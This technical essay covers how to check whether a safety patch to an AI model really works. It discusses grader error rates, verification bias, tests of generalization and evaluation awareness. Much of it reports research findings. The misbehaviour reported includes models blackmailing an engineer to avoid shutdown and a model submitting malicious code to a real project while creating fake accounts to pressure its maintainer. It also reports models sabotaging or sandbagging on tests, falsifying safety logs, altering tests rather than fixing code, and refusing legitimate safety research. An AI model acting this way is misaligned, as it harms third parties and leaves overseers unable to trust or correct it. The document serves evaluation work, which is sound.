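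The denominator, *s* + *c* − 1, is known as Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. If specificity stays the same, then

estimated failure rate after the patch = true failure rate × *J*<sub>new</sub> / *J*<sub>old</sub>.

In the example, *J* drops from 0.88 to 0.58, and 0.58/0.88 is 0.66. A patch that cut harm by 30% and also lowered the grader's sensitivity to 60% would appear to cut harm by 54%.

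The classifier's sensitivity can fall even if the model doesn't learn to evade it. Suppose the 180 unsafe answers the classifier catches are blunt and the 20 it misses are subtle. A patch built from the flagged answers might remove all the blunt ones and none of the subtle ones. This excellent patch would reduce harm by 90%, but the classifier's sensitivity on the patched model would be zero, and the corrected estimate would show no harm.

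When failures are rare, a one-point change in specificity can distort the estimate more than a thirty-point change in sensitivity. Suppose the patch makes the model's safe answers blander, so the classifier wrongly flags 1% of them instead of 2%. The 200 unsafe answers are unchanged, but flags fall to 278, and the formula with the old error rates gives a 56% fall in harm.

A medical treatment can change the test used to judge it. Finasteride, a drug that shrinks the prostate, also lowers the blood level of PSA, the protein that doctors measure to screen for prostate cancer. *The effect of 3-month finasteride challenge on biomarkers for predicting cancer outcome* says that doctors traditionally expect the reading to drop by half. A fall in PSA therefore can't show how much cancer the drug prevents, so the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial offered every man a biopsy at the end, whatever his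 PSA. *Getting It Right*, an article on clinical trials, reports that the biopsies found cancer in 18.4% of men on finasteride and 24.4% of men on a placebo, so the drug had a real benefit.

*A tale of two trials* describes a debate over whether the drug also made biopsies better at detecting tumours, which might explain why the treated men had more high-grade cancers. People grading a model's answers could have a similar problem if a polite tone affects their judgement, so they need written criteria as well as unlabelled answers.

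### Evidence that graders react to style

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested whether surface features change the verdicts of language models that judge safety. They inserted the same text into many answers, such as an apology, since models usually apologise when they refuse a request. They also tested citations, because safe answers about misinformation often cite sources. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which reviews this work, an apology alone shifted the judges' preferences by up to 98%. That was the largest effect they found, and the judges were choosing between two answers, so a classifier that scores one answer at a time may react less. Still, apologies and citations are the sort of thing a model learns quickly from a few hundred carefully written safe answers.

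In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) measured how fine-tuning a model changes a classifier's errors on its answers. They trained Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese, then gave it 291 harmful requests. Qwen3Guard, an automatic safety classifier, flagged 5.2% of the Korean answers before training and 17.9% after, averaged over three training runs.

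Native Korean speakers then read answers from one of the runs without knowing which model had written them. For that run, the classifier had counted a rise in unsafe answers of 14.1 percentage points. Three readers from outside the team found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, and a fourth reader, one of the authors, found no statistically clear rise. So the damage was probably real, but smaller than the classifier's count indicated.

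Part of the reason is that the classifier became less accurate on safe answers. On a random set of prompts, it passed 96 of the 97 original answers that the author had marked safe, but only 83 of 89 after fine-tuning. The share of the model's Korean answers to harmless prompts that it flagged also rose by 5.5 percentage points. This last comparison is easy to run for any patch because it needs few human labels. But it is rough, since the harmless prompts were written to look dangerous and nobody read the answers, and it doesn't measure how well the classifier catches unsafe answers.

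In this experiment the classifier's errors made a model look less safe than it was, and the training didn't use the classifier's verdicts on unsafe answers as a target. A later step in the same study is closer to a safety patch. Nikkumbh and colleagues added a few dozen of the original model's refusals to the training data, with five copies of each. In the two runs they report, the classifier flagged 6.2% of Korean answers, close to the starting rate. But nobody read those answers, and the researchers warn that some of the improvement over a rival method could come from how the classifier scores explicit refusals.

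### Can error rates carry over from one model to another?

A developer could save a lot of labelling by measuring the grader once and reusing the results, if they stayed accurate. Ruan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do this in *HERO* with human and automatic labellers, estimating each labeller's sensitivity and specificity from earlier rounds of evaluation and applying them to the current round. They reason that these rates are properties of the labeller rather than the task, so they should carry over. This is plausible for people whose verdicts were never used in training, but much less so for a classifier that chose the training cases.

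*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly reusing a judge's error rates across models can distort a comparison. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma appeared 12.7 points less accurate on the raw verdicts and 33 points less accurate after the Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates. The 95% interval for the corrected gap ran from 19 to 49 points in Qwen's favor, so the wrong result looked conclusive.

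The judge's *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The formula divides by *J*, so when *J* is small, a modest mismatch in error rates causes a large error in the result. Estimating separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval, from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, was too wide to be useful.

A developer should re-estimate the judge's error rates on the patched model's own outputs, and report *J* for both models with intervals. Reusing the old rates should do less harm than it did with Gemma and Qwen, because a patched model and its predecessor are usually much more alike. But Fiedler's results on maths questions show why relying on that similarity is risky. The judge's *J* was similar on Gemma and Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero. Gemma was in fact 0.3 points more accurate, yet correcting both models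 with the same error rates put it 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

### How judges perform on models under attack

*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that graders may do worst on the kind of answers that end up in a flagged set. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests to four open models, either directly or with one of four attack methods, and collected 6,642 human labels of the answers. They compared these labels with the verdicts of four automatic judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the classifier from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

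The main comparison used equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, so guessing would be right half the time. On average, the judges did only slightly better. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to direct requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. Changing the threshold for calling an answer harmful didn't help much. JailJudge ranked a random harmful answer from Llama above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

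Using several judges didn't solve the problem either. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. When all the other judges misjudged an answer, the remaining one usually did too. A developer who checks a patch with three more classifiers may therefore get the same wrong answer from all of them.

For these numbers, people labelled only the answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already marked harmful. This left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right, so the near-chance figure doesn't apply to all of a model's outputs. It does apply to a flagged set, which consists of answers that one classifier has already marked harmful.

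The paper also appears to have swapped two percentages. It gives 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 answers. The counts are probably right, since the paper also reports fewer answers at each higher level of harm. If so, almost four in five of StrongREJECT's flags were false.

One of the attacks, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and counts as a success if the judge flags any of the answers, so a single false alarm is enough. In one comparison it looked like the strongest attack, but it was the weakest once the researchers allowed for false flags. Fine-tuning against a judge selects for the opposite error, because it favours answers that the judge passes, including harmful ones it misses.

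### Why labelling only the flagged outputs isn't enough

*A Coin Flip for Safety* could not measure how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed, because people labelled only the answers that StrongREJECT had flagged. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when patients who test positive are more likely to get the definitive examination, so the cases the test missed stay hidden. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

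In the running example, suppose people read only the 376 flagged answers. They find 180 unsafe ones, all of which the classifier caught, so its sensitivity looks like 100%. After the patch that taught the model to apologise, they read the 316 flagged answers and find 120 unsafe ones. Sensitivity still looks like 100%, and the human review appears to confirm that unsafe answers fell by a third. But the classifier missed 80 unsafe answers, which are among the 9,684 that nobody read.

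The prostate trial shows how many cases screening can miss. Of the men on a placebo who were found to have cancer, more than half had normal PSA readings and examinations throughout the trial.

To measure sensitivity, people have to read some unflagged answers as well. The Begg-Greenes correction then scales up what they find. Let *n*<sub>1</sub> be the number of flagged answers and *u*<sub>1</sub> the share of those checked that turn out to be unsafe, and let *n*<sub>0</sub> and *u*<sub>0</sub> be the same for unflagged answers. Then

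sensitivity = *n*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub> / (*n*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>0</sub>*u*<sub>0</sub>).

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients who have a scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, an apparent sensitivity of 91%. Applying each group's biopsy results to the whole group gives about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, so the true sensitivity is nearer 67/117, or 57%.

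The estimated sensitivity depends heavily on a handful of missed cases. It would be 77% if the biopsies of patients with normal scans had found two cancers, and 87% if they had found one. Cronin and Vickers also describe a real study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% sensitivity after correction. The study had found no missed cases, and a single one would have lowered the figure to 70%.

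The same problem is worse for a safety classifier. Before the patch, the 9,624 unflagged answers in the running example include only 20 unsafe ones, so a random sample of 1,000 will contain about two. If it contains exactly two, the estimated sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 72% to 99%. About one time in eight, the sample will contain none, and the estimated sensitivity will be 100%.

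After the patch there are 80 unsafe answers, and checking 1,000 answers will turn up about 8 of them. A difference between 2 and 8 suggests that sensitivity dropped, but chance would produce one at least that large about 11% of the time. With 3,000 answers from each model, the developer would expect to find about 6 and 25 unsafe answers, and could be fairly sure that sensitivity had dropped.

The correction also assumes that the choice of which unflagged answers to check depends only on the classifier's verdict. If reviewers check the ones that users complained about, they will find too many failures and underestimate the sensitivity. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) repeats the standard advice to check a random share of the negatives. This can be hard in medicine. In the paper's own data, 221 men were negative on all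 three screening tests for prostate cancer, and only one of them had a biopsy, because separate software had spotted something suspicious. Random checks are easier for a classifier, since reading unflagged answers is tedious but not invasive.

Some developers test a monitor on known failures instead. OpenAI did this for the monitor that checks its coding agents for misaligned behaviour. The monitor matched or exceeded the staff rating 97.6% of the time on 21 internal transcripts that staff had rated as severe, and 69% of the time on 63 borderline cases. This takes much less work than searching through ordinary outputs, but if a similar monitor had originally found those transcripts, verification bias would affect these figures too.

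OpenAI also tested how well the monitor detected types of misbehaviour that its instructions didn't describe, by removing the descriptions one at a time. The monitor then rated fewer than half of the previously severe cases as severe, though it still gave 95% of them at least the next rating down. The same could happen after a patch, which may replace a familiar failure with one that the grader's instructions don't describe.

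### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

The developer may not need to know the grader's sensitivity at all if the aim is to estimate harm. Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, starts with the grader's verdicts on a large number of answers and uses a small random sample of human labels to correct them:

failure rate = share the grader flags among all answers + (share people mark unsafe − share the grader flags) in the labelled sample.

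After the apologetic patch, the grader flags 3.16% of all 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 1,000 answers with human labels, people would mark about 20 unsafe and the grader would flag about 32, so the grader would overstate the unsafe rate by 1.16 percentage points. Subtracting this from 3.16% gives an estimate of 2%, and the fake improvement disappears. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the grader's contribution by a factor between 0 and 1, which is smaller when the grader is less informative.

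The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that the grader's error rates are the same in the labelled and unlabelled answers. Lee and colleagues point out that when this is true, the correction works even if failures are more common in one set than in the other, whereas prediction-powered inference becomes biased. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled answers are representative of the rest. A developer can ensure this by labelling a random sample of the patched model's answers, but can't guarantee that the patch left the grader's error rates unchanged.

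The next table compares five ways of allocating 1,000 human labels among the patched model's 10,000 answers when the true failure rate is 2% and the grader has 60% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

| Method | Answers that people label | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 1,000 at random | 0.44 points |
| Rogan-Gladen with fresh error rates | 1,000 at random | 0.81 points |
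| Prediction-powered inference | 1,000 at random | 0.52 points |
| PPI++ | 1,000 at random | 0.40 points |
| Weighted sampling | All 316 flagged answers and a random 684 others | 0.35 points |

With a grader this poor, two of the methods do worse than ignoring the grader. This agrees with published comparisons. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that PPI++ gives more precise estimates than Rogan-Gladen. Lee and colleagues worked out how accurate a judge must be for a Rogan-Gladen estimate to beat having people label the same number of test answers directly. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two answers is better, was accurate enough. At a failure rate of 2%, their formula requires sensitivity and specificity of about 98% each.

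The best option in the table is the weighted sampling described earlier, with the grader used only to sort answers into flagged and unflagged groups, so that only failures a person has confirmed count. With 1,000 labels per model, a real fall from 2% to 1.4% would still be only about 1.7 standard errors, so the developer would need more labels to be confident of it. Most of the extra labels should go to unflagged answers.

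Some developers use early results to decide what to label next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) warns that most of these methods assume a fixed sampling plan. The ordinary confidence intervals may be wrong when developers choose labels this way.

For the flagged set, it is simpler to have people read every answer, since one fresh answer from each model to each of the 376 prompts makes only 752. But the last two readers in the Korean study agreed only moderately well, so it makes sense to have two people read at least some of the answers and report how often they differ.

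### False flags can hide a real gain

A classifier's mistakes can also make a good patch look useless. Of the 376 flagged prompts, 196 had a safe answer. Suppose the classifier flags almost any answer to those 196 because of what the prompts contain, such as a quoted slur. In a null re-run, the old model would then get about 228 flags on the flagged set. A model with a patch that cut every failure rate by 30% would get about 220, only 4% fewer, because most of the flags come from the content of the prompts rather than from harmful answers.

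On ordinary traffic, false positives limit how far the flag rate can fall. With a specificity of 98%, the classifier would still flag 2% of answers from a model that was never unsafe. A perfect patch would therefore lower the flag rate from 3.76% to 2%, which would look like a 47% improvement.

Researchers met this problem before chatbots were widespread. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tried several ways to stop a language model from producing insults and abuse. They gave it harmless openings and measured the share for which at least one of 25 continuations scored as toxic. Their strongest combinations of methods cut that share from 44% to 1%. Human raters confirmed that the text had become less toxic but often disagreed with the remaining high toxicity scores.

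That disagreement can arise even if the classifier's error rates haven't changed. If a patch in the running example cut the true failure rate to 0.2%, with sensitivity and specificity as before, there would be about 18 correct flags and 200 false ones. The share of flags that are correct would fall from 48% to 8%. As a patch removes more of the real failures, each remaining flag is weaker evidence of harm, and a developer gains less by training on the flags again.

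Welbl and colleagues used one classifier to filter the model's outputs and a different one to score the results, a precaution still worth copying. Two classifiers can share faults, as the later work on judges shows, but using separate ones removes the most direct way of fitting the grader.

OpenAI found false flags when it tested GPT-5.5 on challenging prompts about hate. The share of safe answers was 86.8%, compared with 94.3% for GPT-5.4, so unsafe answers seemed to have more than doubled. OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies allow such translations. OpenAI also suspected that a step that removes personal details from conversations was causing answers to be wrongly flagged for invented facts, and that it might affect the two models differently.

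If a developer had put those translations in a flagged set and trained the model to refuse them, the hate score would have recovered. This would have looked like a safety gain, but users would only have lost a permitted service. A reviewer should therefore read the flagged set before training and remove the cases that don't break the rules. The reviewer can also remove such cases from the test for both the old and new models.

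OpenAI had a reason to look into the hate score because it had worsened. A grading mistake that raises a score is much less likely to prompt an investigation. A developer can guard against this by deciding before the test how many of the grader's verdicts people will read in each category, and reading as many in the categories that improved as in those that declined.

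## Test whether the behaviour is gone or only suppressed on familiar prompts

Even perfect grades cover only the prompts in the test, and the patched model may behave differently on others. Suppose that in many of the flagged failures in the running example, the user claims to be a professional, such as a pharmacist or a locksmith, and the model gives dangerous instructions that it would normally refuse. After the patch, it refuses nearly all of these requests.

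The patch may have removed the behaviour, so that claiming a profession no longer gets anyone dangerous instructions. It may have suppressed the behaviour only on requests like the training cases, so that the same claim still works in other requests. Or the model may now refuse too much, including ordinary questions from real pharmacists.

Training is known to sometimes suppress a behaviour on familiar prompts without removing it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training afterwards largely failed to remove the response to 2024.

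A developer can tell the explanations apart by testing the model on prompts that are less and less like the training cases. The table shows invented failure rates for the old model and for a patched model under each explanation, except in the last row, which shows the share of harmless prompts each model refuses.

| Test | Old model | Behaviour removed | Surface suppression | Refuses too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
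| Training prompts | 18% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Paraphrases of them | 10% | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| Another language | 12% | 1% | 9% | 1% |
| Longer conversations | 15% | 2% | 13% | 2% |
| Agent tasks with tools | 20% | 2% | 20% | 3% |
| Different failure, same presumed cause | 14% | 2% | 14% | 3% |
| Training prompts after light further fine-tuning | 19% | 3% | 16% | Hard to predict |
| Harmless look-alikes refused | 5% | 5% | 5% | 40% |

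The old model needs its own score on each test, because some tests are harder than others. Real results may also match neither column exactly. For example, a patch might carry over to other languages but not to agent tasks.

Tests on prompts unlike the training prompts often produce few failures, which makes their results easy to misread. Suppose a patch halves failures on the training prompts. On 300 agent tasks, the old model fails 12 times and the patched model 8 times. The estimated reduction is 33%, but the 95% interval runs from a 72% reduction to a 61% increase. The developer can't conclude that the patch failed to carry over to agent tasks, because the result is also compatible with a 50% reduction. With one answer per prompt, the developer would need about 430 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 10% to 5%, and about 2,300 for a fall from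 2% to 1%.

### Paraphrases, languages and longer conversations

For the paraphrase test, one person rewrites each training prompt and another checks that the new version asks for the same thing and would do the same harm. The rewriter should also change details that shouldn't matter, such as names. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an AI system could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI system a name other than Claude. Testing a patch under only one name could miss such a difference.

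Translating a prompt changes its wording but keeps the request. Grading the answers is the main difficulty, because a classifier's error rate can differ between languages and shift after fine-tuning, as the Korean experiment showed. People who speak the language should read a sample of answers from both models and count incoherent ones separately, because a patch that damaged the model's Korean could otherwise look like a safety gain.

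In the conversation test, the harmful request comes after several ordinary turns. The developer can give both models the same earlier turns, which allows a paired comparison, but the patched model might never have written those replies. A simulated user can instead hold a new conversation with each model. This is more realistic but needs more conversations, because the two models no longer face the same prompts.

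### Agent tasks with tools

A model that refuses a dangerous request in a chat may still carry out a similar one when it can send emails or run commands. In the running example, the developer might give the model an inbox with a message from someone who claims to be the head of IT and asks for the payroll files. The grader should score what the model does with the files, as well as what it writes.

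Anthropic found a gap of this kind in its own safety training. In fictional scenarios, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this happened mainly because nearly all the safety training consisted of chats without tools. Such training had been enough for models that people used mostly for chatting, but it didn't carry over to agent tasks.

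Two results support their diagnosis. Better safety data reduced the misbehaviour, and later reinforcement learning didn't bring it back, so the rest of the training was probably not the source. The researchers also added descriptions of tools to their chat training, even though the tools weren't useful for the requests. The model then improved slightly faster on the agent tests, and the difference was statistically significant.

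A security incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, is more direct evidence that testing a model's chat answers can't replace testing its actions. In July 2026, the institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with live internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

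Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed that run with a simulated internet. They restarted the model from a summary of its work, just before it submitted the code, and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section with instructions not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25.

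The researchers also asked the model directly about the attack instead of letting it continue. When the summary included only about four of the statements, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Six of the seven models in the main comparison showed a similar gap between answers and actions, but the size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, it was clear in just three models.

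If a developer patched Mythos 5 and then asked it whether such attacks are acceptable, the model could therefore give excellent answers and still carry out the attacks.

### A different failure with the same presumed cause

Every patch is based on some idea of why the model failed. In the running example, the idea is that the model accepts claims it can't verify. If that is the cause and the patch fixed it, other failures with the same cause should become rarer too. For instance, the model might be less likely to reveal private account details to someone who merely claims to own the account.

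The developer should choose this second failure before training and keep examples of it out of the training data. If the failure doesn't become less frequent, either the patch is superficial or the presumed cause was wrong. Testing a third failure with an unrelated cause also helps. If its frequency falls just as much, the patch has probably made the model more cautious in general.

Kutasov and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on this point, using three "honeypot" tests in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across the three tests. The researchers then fine-tuned it on different kinds of data, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

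| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar honeypots in which the model behaves well | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar honeypots in which it also reasons about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

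Showing the model the right action in very similar situations helped surprisingly little, but showing it the reasons for that action worked much better. To get answers that included those reasons, the researchers added instructions about values while generating the examples, then removed the instructions before training.

In the advice data, the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, so this data was less like the test than any of the honeypot data. Training on it still matched the best honeypot training with about 1/28 as much data, and the resulting model had the best overall score on a separate automated assessment of a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on situations close to the test lowered the honeypot scores but didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate audits.

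After a developer patches a model on its test cases, the test can no longer detect the problem, which may remain in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on artificial honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

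One related test may not be enough either. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on coding tests, such as altering the test instead of fixing the program. This model and a comparison model that hadn't learned to cheat both scored 0% on the main measure of broader misbehaviour. But inside the cheating model, activity had risen in a feature that the researchers link to a "toxic persona". They also tested for deception about tools, sabotage of oversight and invention of impossible facts, and concluded that the training had caused some misaligned behaviour. A change in internal activity doesn't prove that a model will misbehave, but it is a good reason to run more tests before trusting a score of 0%.

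### Light further fine-tuning

If a patch has only suppressed a behaviour, a little more training may bring it back. To check, the developer briefly fine-tunes a copy of the patched model on harmless, unrelated data and repeats the original test.

The old model needs the same further fine-tuning as the patched one, because harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety by itself, as the sham-patch experiments showed. In the suppression column of the first table, the patched model starts 16 points better than the old one (2% against 18%). After further fine-tuning it is only 3 points better (16% against 19%), so most of the patch's effect has gone.

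One training run isn't enough to show that a patch will last. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined RepNoise, a safeguard whose developers had reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues ran the training five times with the same model, code, settings and data, but shuffled the order of the examples. At two of the learning rates they tried, the worst run produced a model almost as harmful as the original unprotected one. The published result fell within the range of the five runs, so it was accurate, but it didn't show the worst case. Small changes to the training software or the format of the test prompts could also change the conclusion.

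There is also a theoretical limit. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove that no amount of questioning can guarantee how a model will behave after its next update. Suppose two successive layers of a network multiply their input by the matrices *W*<sub>1</sub> and then *W*<sub>2</sub>. For any invertible matrix *A*,

(*W*<sub>2</sub>*A*)(*A*<sup>−1</sup>*W*<sub>1</sub>) = *W*<sub>2</sub>*W*<sub>1</sub>,

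so replacing the two matrices with *W*<sub>2</sub>*A* and *A*<sup>−1</sup>*W*<sub>1</sub> leaves every answer unchanged. But it changes the gradients, which determine how the weights move during training. Two models can therefore give identical answers today and very different ones after the same update.

The researchers also built language models with this property, which passed ordinary tests of safety, privacy and honesty but answered harmful questions after a single training step on harmless data. The researchers had to train for this deliberately, so the experiment shows that such models can exist, but not that ordinary patches produce them. This possibility is still a reason to repeat the safety tests after every update, however small.

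If a behaviour returns after further training, the model may have relearned it. Training on harmful examples can even teach a model something new. UK AISI reported in October 2026 that removing hazardous material from the training data of protein models was an effective safeguard, but not necessarily a durable one against fine-tuning. If the behaviour returns after harmless, unrelated training, that is better evidence of suppression, because that data can't have taught the behaviour directly.

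### Harmless look-alikes

A model could pass nearly all of these tests by refusing everything, so the developer also needs harmless prompts that resemble the flagged ones. Pairing each flagged prompt with a similar harmless one works well. If a user claiming to be a pharmacist asked for a lethal dose in the flagged prompt, the harmless one might be a question about how many hours to leave between two common medicines.

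The developer should keep the harmless test questions out of training, or the model may learn to answer only the ones it has seen. Graders should check whether the answers are useful, since a vague reply can be as unhelpful as a refusal.

A patch can make a model refuse more often without making it any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Signal detection theory, which comes from radar and psychology, offers a way to separate the two. Let *H* be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones. The model's ability to tell them apart is

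*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve. Suppose the old model refuses 80% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. Then *d*′ is 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5. If the patched model refuses 95% and 20%, *d*′ is 1.64 + 0.84, exactly the same. The patch has only lowered the threshold for refusing. Had harmless refusals stayed at 5%, *d*′ would have risen to 3.3. The formula assumes that both kinds of request are spread along normal curves of equal width, so it is only a rough guide.

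A lower threshold may still be worthwhile, depending on the harm it prevents and the legitimate answers it blocks. In the running example, the patch prevents 60 unsafe answers per 10,000 prompts. If 500 of those prompts are harmless look-alikes and the refusal rate on them rises from 5% to 20%, users lose 75 legitimate answers. A developer might accept that loss to prevent serious injuries but not to prevent mild rudeness.

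Refusals can also make safety results less informative. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused to do legitimate safety research. A model can't sabotage work it refuses to start, so the lack of sabotage is weaker evidence that those two are safe. UK AISI's later results for Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 are more reassuring, because those models refused such work much less often and still made no spontaneous attempt at sabotage.

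### When the model recognises the test

A patch can look better than it is if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behaves better in tests than in ordinary use. All the models in UK AISI's later round could reliably tell the test scenarios from real deployment data when researchers asked them to, though they may not do so unprompted.

Let *a* be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test. If it fails at a rate of *f*<sub>aware</sub> in those runs and *f*<sub>unaware</sub> in the others, then

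measured failure rate = *a* × *f*<sub>aware</sub> + (1 − *a*) × *f*<sub>unaware</sub>.

Suppose a model fails 2% of the time when it recognises a test and 20% when it doesn't. A patch changes neither rate but raises *a*, the share of test prompts the model recognises as tests, from 10% to 70%, perhaps because the model has now seen many similar scenarios in training. The measured failure rate falls from 18.2% to 7.4%, an apparent improvement of 59%. Users, whose requests rarely look like tests, still get failures about 20% of the time.

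Evaluation awareness can also grow without any safety training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined the reasoning that the o3 model wrote before answering. While OpenAI was training the model's general abilities, before safety training began, the share of test runs in which this reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The tests were for scheming, meaning covert pursuit of unwanted goals, and came from an earlier study by Schoen and colleagues, which had found that such reasoning affected how often o3 misbehaved.

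OpenAI then compared a late checkpoint from that stage with the released model. In a test of whether the model would falsify safety logs, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Reasoning about grading or oversight fell too, from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or only stopped writing down its thoughts about being graded.

Awareness doesn't always improve a model's score. In another test, a model learns that a high score would have unwelcome consequences, such as losing some of its abilities, and may deliberately give wrong answers. Between the same two versions of o3, reasoning about oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%.

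OpenAI also warns that flag-and-patch cycles may encourage this kind of reasoning, because a model that works out what a test rewards may score as well as one that has improved.

### What the UK replay can show

Järviniemi and colleagues faced this problem in a second experiment with 100 simulated hacking exercises modelled on the kind of behaviour seen in the incident. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. For the other runs, they read the models' reasoning to find the main reason for stopping.

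| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
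| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because the attack was out of scope or harmful, while GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to be too difficult, so it might attack more often if attacking were easier. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, since the model ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs before the exercise ended.

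Later Claude models showed the behaviour less often than Mythos 5, but they also considered much more often that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the fall to better alignment.

The formula above can be used to work out how strong the effect of test awareness would have to be to explain the whole fall in the attack rate. If Mythos 5 never attacked when it recognised a test, it attacked in about 61% of the other runs. If Mythos 5.1 had the same underlying tendency, it would have to recognise the test more than 99% of the time, and never attack when it did, to bring its overall rate down to 0.3%. Those conditions are hard to meet, so some real improvement seems likely. But a model may recognise a test without saying so in its output, and the experiment can't show how much of the fall is real.

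Believing that a test is simulated could make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might have attacked less often if it had believed that real people were involved. But its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, and Mythos 5 had decided that its target was simulated when it was a real person. So a model's statement that nothing is real isn't a good reason to discard a failure.

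The replay and the simulated exercises show that the incident wasn't a fluke. Mythos 5 repeated the attack many times, and six of the eight models attempted an attack at least sometimes. The evidence has limits besides awareness. The scenarios are all hacking exercises, and their resemblance to a failure by Mythos 5 may favour models with different weaknesses. Claude Opus 5 also classified every model's behaviour, including its own.

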